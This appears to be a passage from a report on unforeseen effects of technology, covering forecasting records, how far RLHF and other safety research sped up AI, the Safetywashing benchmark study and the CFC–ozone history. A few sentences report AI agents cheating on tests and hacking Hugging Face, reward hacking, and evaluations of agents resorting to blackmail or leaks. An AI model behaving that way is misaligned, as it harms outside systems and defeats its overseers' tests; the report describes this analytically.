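Rosenberg points out that unexpected benefits are common in medicine, even though harmful side effects get more publicity. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions, and later for more than 20 conditions, including high blood pressure and alcoholism.

In *Is Technology Our Enemy?*, the economic historian Mokyr (2023) is more pessimistic and thinks most unintended consequences are probably negative. He gives the example of the Haber-Bosch process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertiliser. By 2000 it supplied half the nutrients in the world's crops, but nitrogen pollution had also created large "dead zones" in coastal waters. His explanation is that many inventions work before anybody understands why.

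Rosenberg and Mokyr may both be right, because they are counting different things. People adopt a new use if it benefits them, so unexpected uses tend to be good for at least the people who choose them. Nobody chooses a side effect such as water pollution, so we have no similar reason to expect side effects to be good. A new use can still harm others if the person who benefits is a criminal or a polluter.

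Mokyr also applies the argument to AI, saying that scientists don't know enough to estimate AI's possible side effects. He finds it hard to see how AI could threaten human survival the way nuclear weapons do. But if nobody can estimate the effects, the fact that a disaster is hard to imagine is only weak evidence that it won't happen.

### Stealth aircraft and the machine gun

In the Soviet Union, it was somebody's job to foresee military uses of radar research. In the 1960s the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev developed a method for calculating how radar waves scatter from objects with edges. IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* explains that the method accounts for uneven electric currents on a surface, which earlier methods left out. The EurAsian Times reports that the Soviet authorities let Ufimtsev publish abroad because they thought the work had no significant military or economic value.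 Denys Overholser, an engineer at the American aircraft maker Lockheed, read the work, and the method was central to the design of stealth aircraft.

Sandberg describes Ufimtsev's work as an attempt to create surfaces that did not reflect radar, which would make the censors look careless. The IEEE's account suggests the work was a more general method for calculating reflections. If that is right, the censors' mistake is easier to understand, because the method became militarily useful only when someone wanted an aircraft that reflected very little radar. Still, the censors were specialists looking for military uses during the Cold War, and they examined the text itself. Most funders and ethics committees would be less able to foresee such uses. Nobody seems to have counted how many harmless papers the same censors correctly passed, so their accuracy is unknown.

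Hiram Maxim, by contrast, knew what his machine gun was for. When the writer Havelock Ellis asked him whether it would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. Sandberg notes that people have made similar false claims about many other weapons. Maxim understood what the gun could do but misjudged how governments would respond to it. He was also selling the gun, and an inventor's forecast deserves less trust when the inventor profits from being believed.

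### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Famous mistakes are a biased sample, so scoring a complete set of forecasts is a better test. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely before the end of the century. Reviewers judged slightly fewer than half of the forecasts correct and on time. The figure was about 80% for computers and communications and below 50% for the other fields.

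That result goes against the idea that general-purpose technologies are always the hardest to forecast. Kahn and Wiener's list even included uses, such as home computers and pocket telephones. They probably succeeded partly because electronic components were improving steadily, so a forecaster could ask what people would do with smaller, cheaper versions of existing devices. Companies had also been selling computers for more than 15 years by 1967, so some of the knowledge that Bresnahan considers scarce when a technology is new was already available. However, Albright's score measures how many of the listed innovations happened, so it cannot show how many important ones the list missed.

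A more recent test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, used numerical probabilities. It asked 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters, 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, covers the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025.

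The participants clearly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
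| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results are closely related, since a single wave of better models could produce all of them. Treating them as independent would therefore understate the chance of all four happening, putting it at about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the specialists'. Together, the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, and even a good forecaster will sometimes miss something that large.

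The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes a year, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. So the participants did not underestimate technology in general. A funder who relied on them would have expected too much from two protective technologies and too little from AI.

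Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median did not beat the assumption that current trends would continue.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. The superforecasters' good record on short-term questions is therefore not much evidence for their low estimates of extinction risk, which affect Clancy's conclusions about whether to speed up science. The finding doesn't support the specialists' higher estimates either.

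### What people can and cannot predict about AI

AI developers can predict some things about a language model unusually well, including its average error in predicting text. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, describes how this error falls along a smooth curve as developers train models with more computing power and data. Developers can measure the curve on small models and use it to estimate the error of a much larger one. For instance, if every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by 10%, a thousandfold increase will cut it by about 27%.

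Particular abilities improved much less regularly. Ganguli and colleagues gave the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, got fewer than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. The small models' results gave no reason to expect this.

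Some of these jumps depend on how people measure success. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model must get every step right.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves gradually on each step, but its score on the whole task rises from 11% to 90%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a similar argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). A developer who measures the separate steps may therefore be able to predict a jump. But the developer has to think of the task first, and users will try many tasks that nobody at the company thought of testing.

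Forecasters in 2022 did badly at predicting AI benchmark results, which depended on more than the smooth curve relating error to computing power. They also had to guess how much computing power companies would buy, what new training methods researchers would invent and how a lower error would affect exam scores. They could have been wrong about all three even if they had known the exact curve.

Events in 2026 also show that broad trends are easier to foresee than particular outcomes. Anyone who expected AI to become better at programming could also expect it to find more security flaws, but could hardly have predicted that the patches for a flaw in PHP would bring down a network at the National Security Agency. Researchers had warned for years that AI systems might cheat on their tests, but their warnings did not specify that OpenAI's agents would hack Hugging Face.

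These general predictions are still useful for taking precautions. A company that expects AI agents to cheat can restrict their internet access without knowing which outside system they might attack.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) identifies five areas that AI could change for a very long time: science, cooperation, power, the way people form beliefs, and values. The survey finds that AI could plausibly do good or harm in each. For example, AI might help scientists eliminate diseases or make dangerous pathogens easier to produce. The survey is a good guide to where the effects may appear, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to speed up AI as a whole, because it leaves open whether the overall effect will be good. That depends partly on whether attackers or defenders gain more.

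### Signs of better foresight

If foresight were improving, forecasters would start to beat simple extrapolations of past trends. The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament will have answers in 2030, including some on spending on computer research, employment and the cost of clean hydrogen. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If a group beat the trend in both AI and energy, its success would reflect more than general optimism or pessimism about technology.

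A convincing test of overconfidence needs many questions on separate subjects. If a forecaster accurately gives each of 100 unrelated events a 10% chance, about 10 should happen, and the number will usually fall between 4 and 16. If 25 happen, the forecaster was almost certainly overconfident. Four related questions about AI cannot support such a firm conclusion, however surprising the answers were.

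Forecasters would also need to predict uses, which tournaments rarely test because someone has to think of a use before writing a question about it. Before releasing an AI model, a developer could publish a list of expected uses, stating how likely each is and whether it would do more good than harm. Suppose the list has 50 uses, and two years later independent researchers identify the 30 that mattered most. If 12 of those were on the list, the developer foresaw 40% of the important uses, and 24% of the uses it listed were important. Researchers would have to track both figures over several models, since a developer could raise the first by writing a longer list.

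## How far AI safety research has advanced AI capabilities

The case for accepting capability spillovers is much stronger if they have been small. People argue most about RLHF, because it began as safety research and later helped turn language models into a very popular product. Its history is fairly well documented, but its effect on the pace of AI progress is not.

### From safety research to ChatGPT

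Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. He thought it was one of the simplest plausible ways to align an AI system, but most researchers he talked to before 2017 considered it impractical, because human judgements are expensive. When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he thought of using simulated judgements to show that a practical number would be enough. Amodei, then his manager, convinced him to use judgements from real people from the start.

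In the paper that followed, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better one from each pair. One model learned to predict their choices, and a second learned to behave in ways the first would rate highly. Christiano saw this as a step towards more ambitious methods such as debate.

Applying the method to language models took about two and a half times as long as he had planned. A prototype in mid-2017 looked too weak to be worth expanding. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving, who also wanted to move on to debate, finished its first language project in 2019. To do so, the team had to build a lot of software for training large models. After another paper, the method seemed ready for commercial use, and some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products.

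OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train InstructGPT, which it described in 2022. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a commentary from the time, said that even people who cared only about capabilities should take an interest in the work.

The small InstructGPT model did not know more than the large GPT-3 model, which often failed to do what users asked because it had learned only to continue a piece of text. OpenAI also trained InstructGPT to imitate good answers written by people (supervised training) before applying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so the comparison with GPT-3 measures the combined effect of both methods.

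ChatGPT followed in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. ChatGPT used RLHF, but it was also free, had a convenient chat window, and ran on a better underlying model than the original GPT-3.

### How much sooner?

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, guessed that it could vary by about half from year to year, and attributed half of that variation to how well products did. On these figures, $50–125 billion of investment depended on product success, and ChatGPT would account for 8–20% of that. He thought this share was reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

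Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, partly because he was using a narrower definition of investment. After Habryka explained the total, Christiano said he could probably accept $10 billion. They still disagreed about the money's effect. Christiano thought ChatGPT's release had brought artificial general intelligence forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen.

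A rough calculation shows where the difference comes from. The $10 billion is 2–5% of the total, so if progress is proportional to spending, it produces 2–5% of a year's progress, or about 1.0–2.6 weeks. If spending grows by 50% a year, the same amount of progress would take only 0.3–0.8 weeks three years later. This is close to Christiano's guess of less than a week for an increase that lasts one year. Habryka multiplied the effect by three to five because he expected this money to go more directly towards general AI than most AI investment does. That raises the 1.0–2.6 weeks to about 3–13. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft.

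These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Multiplying them by the share of ChatGPT's effect that depended on RLHF gives the figures for RLHF. Habryka put that share at half or more. Christiano thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, which implies a share close to zero. The table uses 10% to represent a view like his.

| RLHF's share of the effect | If ChatGPT saved 1–4 weeks | If ChatGPT saved 8–16 weeks |
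|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1–3 days | 6–11 days |
| 50% | 4–14 days | 4–8 weeks |

Christiano's two assumptions together imply a speed-up of about a day, and Habryka's imply a month or two. If RLHF accounts for 10% of ChatGPT's effect, the two assumptions contribute about equally to the gap. But its share could be much lower. If supervised training would have worked just as well, RLHF had no effect through ChatGPT, however much ChatGPT itself sped things up. Habryka agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

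Christiano also guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

### Would supervised training have worked as well?

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained with supervised learning and the other with RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which the RLHF model was only modestly better. Critics replied that such comparisons use ordinary requests, while a company also has to worry about what its chatbot will say to people trying to provoke it.

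Habryka's best evidence was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. He believed, based on an outsider's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he thought it much less viable as a product than ChatGPT. Christiano answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. It repeated itself a lot, which earlier models without RLHF did not do. Since the two chatbots differed in many other ways, comparing them can't show whether RLHF made ChatGPT more viable.

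One commenter suggested that RLHF helps only a little with giving good answers and rather more with avoiding bad ones. If so, the safety benefit and the spillover are largely the same, because companies could sell chatbots once the chatbots stopped insulting customers.

### Scaling within OpenAI's safety team

Safety researchers were also among the people who made language models much larger. In a filmed conversation that Anthropic released in December 2024, one of its founders said the whole reason for scaling up the models at OpenAI was that the existing ones "weren't smart enough" for RLHF. Another recalled that the safety team Amodei had started there did this work. The team thought forecasting AI trends would help get people to take safety seriously. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the founders list their safety papers alongside GPT-3 and the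 research on scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and training.

So there is good evidence that safety was one of the motives. It comes from people who now run an AI company and have some reason to present scaling as a safety project, but they gain little by admitting that safety work made AI more powerful. Language models as such, however, did not come out of safety research. Christiano points out that ordinary language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design that GPT-3 uses. Alec Radford at OpenAI then introduced the pretraining of transformers on large amounts of text, which also had nothing to do with alignment.

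How much the safety team sped up scaling is conjecture. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group was among the first to believe models would keep improving with more computing power. In the conversation between Anthropic's founders, one said the field had avoided ambitious ideas until about 2022. If most other researchers were that sceptical, the group may have brought large language models forward by many months, which would be a much larger spillover than any of the estimates for RLHF. But the founders may exaggerate how sceptical others were, since their own view turned out to be right. A proper estimate would require knowing when Google or another company would have trained a model like GPT-3, which can't be determined from the founders' memories.

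### Interpretability and step-by-step supervision

Interpretability research has influenced the design of at least one new kind of model. Researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. In 2022, researchers mostly at Stanford used a simple test based on this finding to work out why an alternative to the transformer that needs less computation did worse on language. They then designed H3, a new component that could pass the test.

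The link between interpretability research and H3 is real, but it is hard to say how much it mattered. The H3 group also used an older memory test that did not come from interpretability, and might have found the same weakness with that test alone. Leading language models remained largely transformers over the next few years, so any speed-up from H3 itself was probably small. Interpretability findings could have had more influence inside companies that never published how they used them.

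Step-by-step supervision may have had a larger effect. It rewards a model for each good step in its reasoning, not only for a correct final answer. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* lists "process-oriented learning" among the company's safety research. This approach appeals to safety researchers because a model rewarded only for results may learn to get them by means its developers would reject.

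In 2023 OpenAI researchers compared two ways of training a model to choose correct solutions to competition mathematics problems. Another model generated many solutions to each problem. The first model chose a correct one for 78% of the problems when it had learned from ratings of individual steps, compared with 72% when it had learned only from final answers. The researchers presented the improvement as a gain for both alignment and performance. A year later OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before it answers.

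The earlier research may have led to o1, but OpenAI has published too little about o1's training to confirm it. Some evidence against a large effect comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that rewarding individual steps had not worked well, and it relied mainly on rewards for correct final answers. Other developers could therefore have built reasoning models without step-by-step supervision, though perhaps later if OpenAI had not already shown that such models were worth building.

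### The Safetywashing study

Case histories cover only the projects that people remember. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) took a more systematic approach, asking whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of capability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by that score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation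 of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

They scored every benchmark so that higher was safer. These are some of the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
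| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

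For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely reflect capability. They also found that more capable models were more sycophantic and contained more information that could help someone make a weapon, so general progress makes some safety problems worse.

How closely calibration, or how correctly a model states its confidence, correlates with accuracy depends heavily on the measure. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 96% with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had only 20%, because the Brier score also penalises uncertainty. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated on yes-or-no questions, but one is always 90% confident and the other always 60%. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the more confident model, which knows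 more, has a much better Brier score (average squared error) of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the other.

### Why the correlations do not measure spillover

A high correlation means that more capable models do better on a safety test, not that safety research made them more capable. Suppose a company does no safety research and trains small, medium and large models. If the larger models are better at both mathematics and moral questions, the correlation is 100% and the spillover is zero. Now suppose that safety researchers discover a method that improves all three models by the same amount. The ranking and the correlation stay the same, even though the spillover could be large.

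The correlations show which benchmarks, such as ETHICS, a team can score higher on simply by building a more capable model. Such benchmarks make spillovers more likely, but the size of the spillovers depends on what teams do.

Ren and colleagues make a stronger claim about scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They argue that much of this research is really about improving performance, and that researchers had increasingly come to use the term for step-by-step feedback and better mathematics. They point out that scores on two datasets common in the field, QuALITY and the science test GPQA, closely track capability. But this is to be expected, since researchers who study how to supervise an expert need questions that only an expert can answer. A method could still help a weaker judge catch an expert's mistakes without making the expert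 any better.

### Later tests

Three studies from 2026 broadly support the view that some safety benchmarks mainly reflect capability, but they also give reason to doubt that "safety" is a single quantity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and analysed 48 of them in detail. Scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks in the same category, though the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, or also refuses harmless ones, were a clear exception.

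In one popular bias test, the model reads a short story that mentions a man and a woman, then has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that the story doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score can't distinguish the two. Desai and colleagues found that this score had more in common with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Companies often report it as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

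In one analysis, benchmarks with the same format resembled each other more than benchmarks about the same concept did, especially when an AI model graded the answers. Some of the correlation between safety and capability tests may therefore come from shared formats such as multiple choice.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, but three abilities explained 77%. One was strictness in refusing requests, and another concerned harm that depends on context. A method can improve one of these without changing the others, so the effect on capabilities measured for one kind of safety research may not apply to another.

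In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which act by themselves instead of only answering questions. They measured general capability with two knowledge tests. More knowledgeable models were better at completing tasks (a correlation of 60%) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44%). The second correlation weakened to −16% when the study expanded from 21 models to 40. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests also disappeared when the number of models rose from 7 to 18. Wang and colleagues warn that small samples produce strong correlations by chance, so the exact figures in the earlier study of 26 models may also be unreliable.

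Models from different developers often differed in safety even when they had similar knowledge. This would make sense if developers can improve safety without adding much capability, but the study was not designed to show cause and effect. The developers also differ in their data, products and much else.

A better test would change one thing at a time. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests giving a model different personality traits and measuring how its scores change. If its safety score changes while its capability score doesn't, the safety benchmark probably measures something more than capability.

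### When AI systems do the research

In 2022 OpenAI announced a plan to build AI systems that could help with alignment research and then use those systems to align their successors. Such systems could probably also help with capability research. This spillover would differ from RLHF's because it would speed up every later project that used the systems.

One critic of the plan estimated that OpenAI then had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 working mainly on alignment. Suppose those numbers stay the same and dangerous AI requires 1,200 researcher-years of capability work. Without AI assistance, that would take 12 years, during which the alignment researchers would do 360 researcher-years of work.

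| Effect of the AI assistant | Years until dangerous AI | Alignment work by then (researcher-years) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 | 360 |
| Both kinds of research 3 times as fast | 4 | 360 |
| Capabilities 3 times as fast, alignment 2 times | 4 | 240 |
| Capabilities 2 times as fast, alignment 3 times | 6 | 540 |
| Only alignment 3 times as fast | 12 | 1,080 |

An assistant that triples the speed of both alignment and capability research doesn't change how much alignment work is done before the danger arrives, but it leaves governments and everyone else only a third of the time to prepare. In general, the amount of alignment work done by then is multiplied by the alignment speed-up divided by the capability speed-up. A company can therefore do harm with an assistant that greatly speeds up alignment research if the assistant speeds up capability research even more.

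AI assistants might speed up alignment research more than capability research, or less. Jan Leike, who helped write OpenAI's plan, argued that alignment research is less mature and still has to work out its basic concepts, so some kinds of assistance might help it more than ordinary machine learning research. But capability research has clearer measures of success, which makes it easier to train an AI system to do it well, and companies have strong commercial reasons to use their assistants for it. The critic expected most of the benefit to go to capabilities by default, and worried that companies would justify building better models by saying the models would be better at alignment research.

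Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, in a small attempt to influence the balance between safety and capability research. The wait restricts how people use the model, which may be easier than building a model that is good at only one kind of research.

### What would settle the size of the effect

An experiment could partly settle the dispute about RLHF. Researchers could take a language model from 2022 and train one version with supervised examples and another with RLHF, spending the same amount on human labour for each. They could give the two versions to randomly chosen users and compare how often people came back, how much they would pay and how many embarrassing answers each version produced. The results would narrow the range of estimates for RLHF's share of the effect, although the experiment wouldn't recreate the excitement of ChatGPT's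 release.

Company records would help establish when others would have done the same. Habryka said he would find an RLHF team in an organisation without close links to Christiano's more convincing than the examples Christiano gave. Old project proposals at Google and elsewhere might show whether such teams were about to form and when those companies planned to train very large language models. Budgets drawn up before November 2022 would show how much of the later spending was already planned.

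A company could time similar alignment and capabilities projects with and without an AI research assistant. It would also need to check the quality of the results, which is harder to do for alignment.

For a new safety method, the developers can test the same model before and after and convert any gain in capability into time. Suppose the method improves the model as much as multiplying its computing power by *m* would, and that the computing power behind leading models grows by a factor of *g* each year. The method is then worth at most

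log *m* / log *g* years

of progress. With *m* = 1.2 and *g* = 4, for example, it is worth about seven weeks. Most of the gain lasts only until someone else would have found the method.

Estimates of how far safety research has advanced capabilities depend heavily on the choice of test. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had about 135 times as many parameters. If we treat that as a 135-fold increase in computing power, the formula gives a speed-up of three and a half years. This is absurd, because people were judging how helpful the answers were, not how much the models could do. Developers who want to know whether a method has brought danger closer should measure the abilities that contribute to that danger, such as writing software, planning and doing AI research.

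## How protective technologies create new dangers in combination with others

Safety research can by itself make an AI model more capable. Many other side effects of protective technologies appear only when those technologies interact with something their makers didn't consider, such as sunlight in the upper atmosphere or a person with hostile aims. Risk specialists have collected examples for decades, mostly from medicine and environmental regulation.

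### Four kinds of risk trade-off

*Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a book of case studies from Harvard, distinguishes the "target risk", which a measure is supposed to reduce, from any "countervailing risk" that the measure adds. It classifies trade-offs by whether the two risks are of the same type and whether they fall on the same people.

| | Same type of risk | Different type of risk |
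|---|---|---|
| Same people | **Risk offset:** a ban on fungicides that may cause cancer lets fungi put other carcinogens into food | **Risk substitution:** less chlorine in drinking water lowers the risk of cancer but lets microbes survive |
| Different people | **Risk transfer:** airbags save adults in crashes but kill some children | **Risk transformation:** closing a polluting factory protects its neighbours but costs its workers their jobs |

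The airbag example comes from Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*. By 1997, according to US government figures, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or about one child for every five people saved. Weaker airbags would have killed fewer children but also saved fewer adults. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, prefers "risk-superior moves", which reduce both risks together. In this case, children moved to the back seat and manufacturers introduced airbags that adjust to the occupant's size.

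A single technology can produce all four kinds of trade-off. Sovacool (2024), in *The low‐carbon risk society*, found examples of each for solar panels, electric cars and energy-saving home improvements. In the case of household solar power, which is meant to limit climate change and make energy more affordable:

- Factories that make thin-film panels use gases that strongly warm the climate (offset).
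- Owners who clean their panels risk electrocution (substitution).
- Electricity companies spread the cost of upgrading the grid over all their customers, so households without panels pay more (transfer).
- Lead and cadmium endanger the workers who make the panels (transformation).

Sovacool looked for examples of every kind and left out the benefits, so his finding doesn't show that solar power does more harm than good. He also points out that he did not compare these risks with those of continuing to burn fossil fuels. A similar search for the side effects of coal would presumably find examples in all four categories too.

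### How often protection backfires

In *Redistributing Risk* (1985), Whipple wrote that no one knew how common such shifts in risk were. He thought that many safety measures, perhaps most, worked without causing a conspicuous one. Later collections of examples have not settled how common they are. Sovacool classified 75 trade-offs from the literature as 19 offsets, 25 substitutions, 14 transfers and 17 transformations, but he chose them for variety, and there is no matching count of measures that caused no trade-off.

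Medicine has better figures because hospitals keep records of individual patients. Wiener describes a Harvard study of more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State, which found that treatment had injured patients in 3.7% of stays. About 14% of those injuries were fatal, so treatment caused a death in roughly one stay in 200. Researchers would need a complete list of protective technologies, including those that caused no harm, and would have to follow each for decades to estimate a similar rate.

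Some well-known examples may also be wrong. Wiener says his own list shows how widespread the concern is, but warns that some of the claims are no doubt exaggerated. In the 2002 law article *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, Rascoff and Revesz repeat the claim that consumers turned to saccharin after a ban on cyclamates, another group of sweeteners, and that researchers then showed saccharin caused cancer too. But the US government had removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000, because the tumours seen in rats came from a process that did not seem to apply to people.

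Rascoff and Revesz mainly object that this kind of analysis counts only the harmful side effects. Tighter limits on carbon monoxide from cars, for example, were meant to reduce air pollution, but they also prevented many deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Wiener thinks three decades of risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm, although he admits that this is difficult to test.

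### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Early refrigerators used unpleasant and dangerous chemicals such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. In 1928 chemists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could do the same job. According to Open University teaching materials, CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable and hardly reacted with anything. Companies began selling them in the early 1930s and later also used them in aerosol cans and foam insulation. CFCs were what this report calls a substitute technology, and they made refrigerators safer.

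CFCs were safe to use in a kitchen because they are so stable, but that stability also made them dangerous in the atmosphere. If *E* tonnes of a gas are released each year and the gas lasts *T* years on average, the amount in the air levels off at *E* × *T*. Sulphur dioxide lasts about a week, so the air holds only about a fiftieth of a year's emissions. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, lasts about 100 years, so the same yearly leak builds up to roughly 5,000 times as much. Its long lifetime also gives it time to drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks it apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction, and can then react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

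In 1930, chemists would have struggled to foresee that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Scientists knew the layer existed, and a chemist could have asked where such a stable gas would end up. But researchers worked out how chlorine destroys ozone only in the early 1970s, and measuring traces of CFCs in the air required a sensitive detector that James Lovelock invented in 1957. Lovelock had the best evidence that CFCs were building up, because he used the detector in 1971 and 1972 to show that one of them had spread across the Atlantic. But he did not know how chlorine destroys ozone, so he missed the danger and wrote that such compounds posed no conceivable hazard.

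Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland combined the two findings in 1974 and warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* treats this as the first clear signal for action, though it notes that some think scientists missed earlier clues. According to the chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community adopted a voluntary limit on production in 1979.

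In May 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica had thinned by nearly 50%, according to Modern Building Services' *Scientist whose work led to phase out of CFCs dies*. Scientists had already correctly warned of ozone loss, but their models predicted a much smaller and slower loss there because they left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. Farman later wrote, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, that society had escaped more by luck than by judgement.

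In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of CFCs (*Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences*, 2013). The Open University points out that they signed before there was evidence linking the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs. However, they already had 13 years of research on the general mechanism by which CFCs could deplete ozone.

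The remedy has worked, but slowly. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. This is roughly the expected decline. If all emissions had stopped in 2000, a gas with an average lifetime of 50 years would have declined by 39% by 2025, and one with a lifetime of 100 years by 22%. WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, but not until about 2066 over Antarctica.

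The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. At its worst in 2025, the hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, but ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the long-term recovery remains on track.

### Replacing the replacement

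Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer less, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not damage it. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Their warming effect was foreseeable, unlike the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer, because the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had shown in 1975 that CFCs trap heat, and HFCs absorb infrared radiation through the same kind of chemical bond.

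HFCs warm the climate, but much less than the CFCs they replaced. According to values that the UN's climate panel published in 2007, a kilogram of CFC-12 causes as much warming over 100 years as 10,900 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while a kilogram of HFC-134a, its usual replacement, causes as much as 1,430. The switch cut the warming from each kilogram by 87%, so the mass emitted would have to grow more than sevenfold to offset the reduction. Growing demand for air conditioning made rapid growth in emissions a real possibility.

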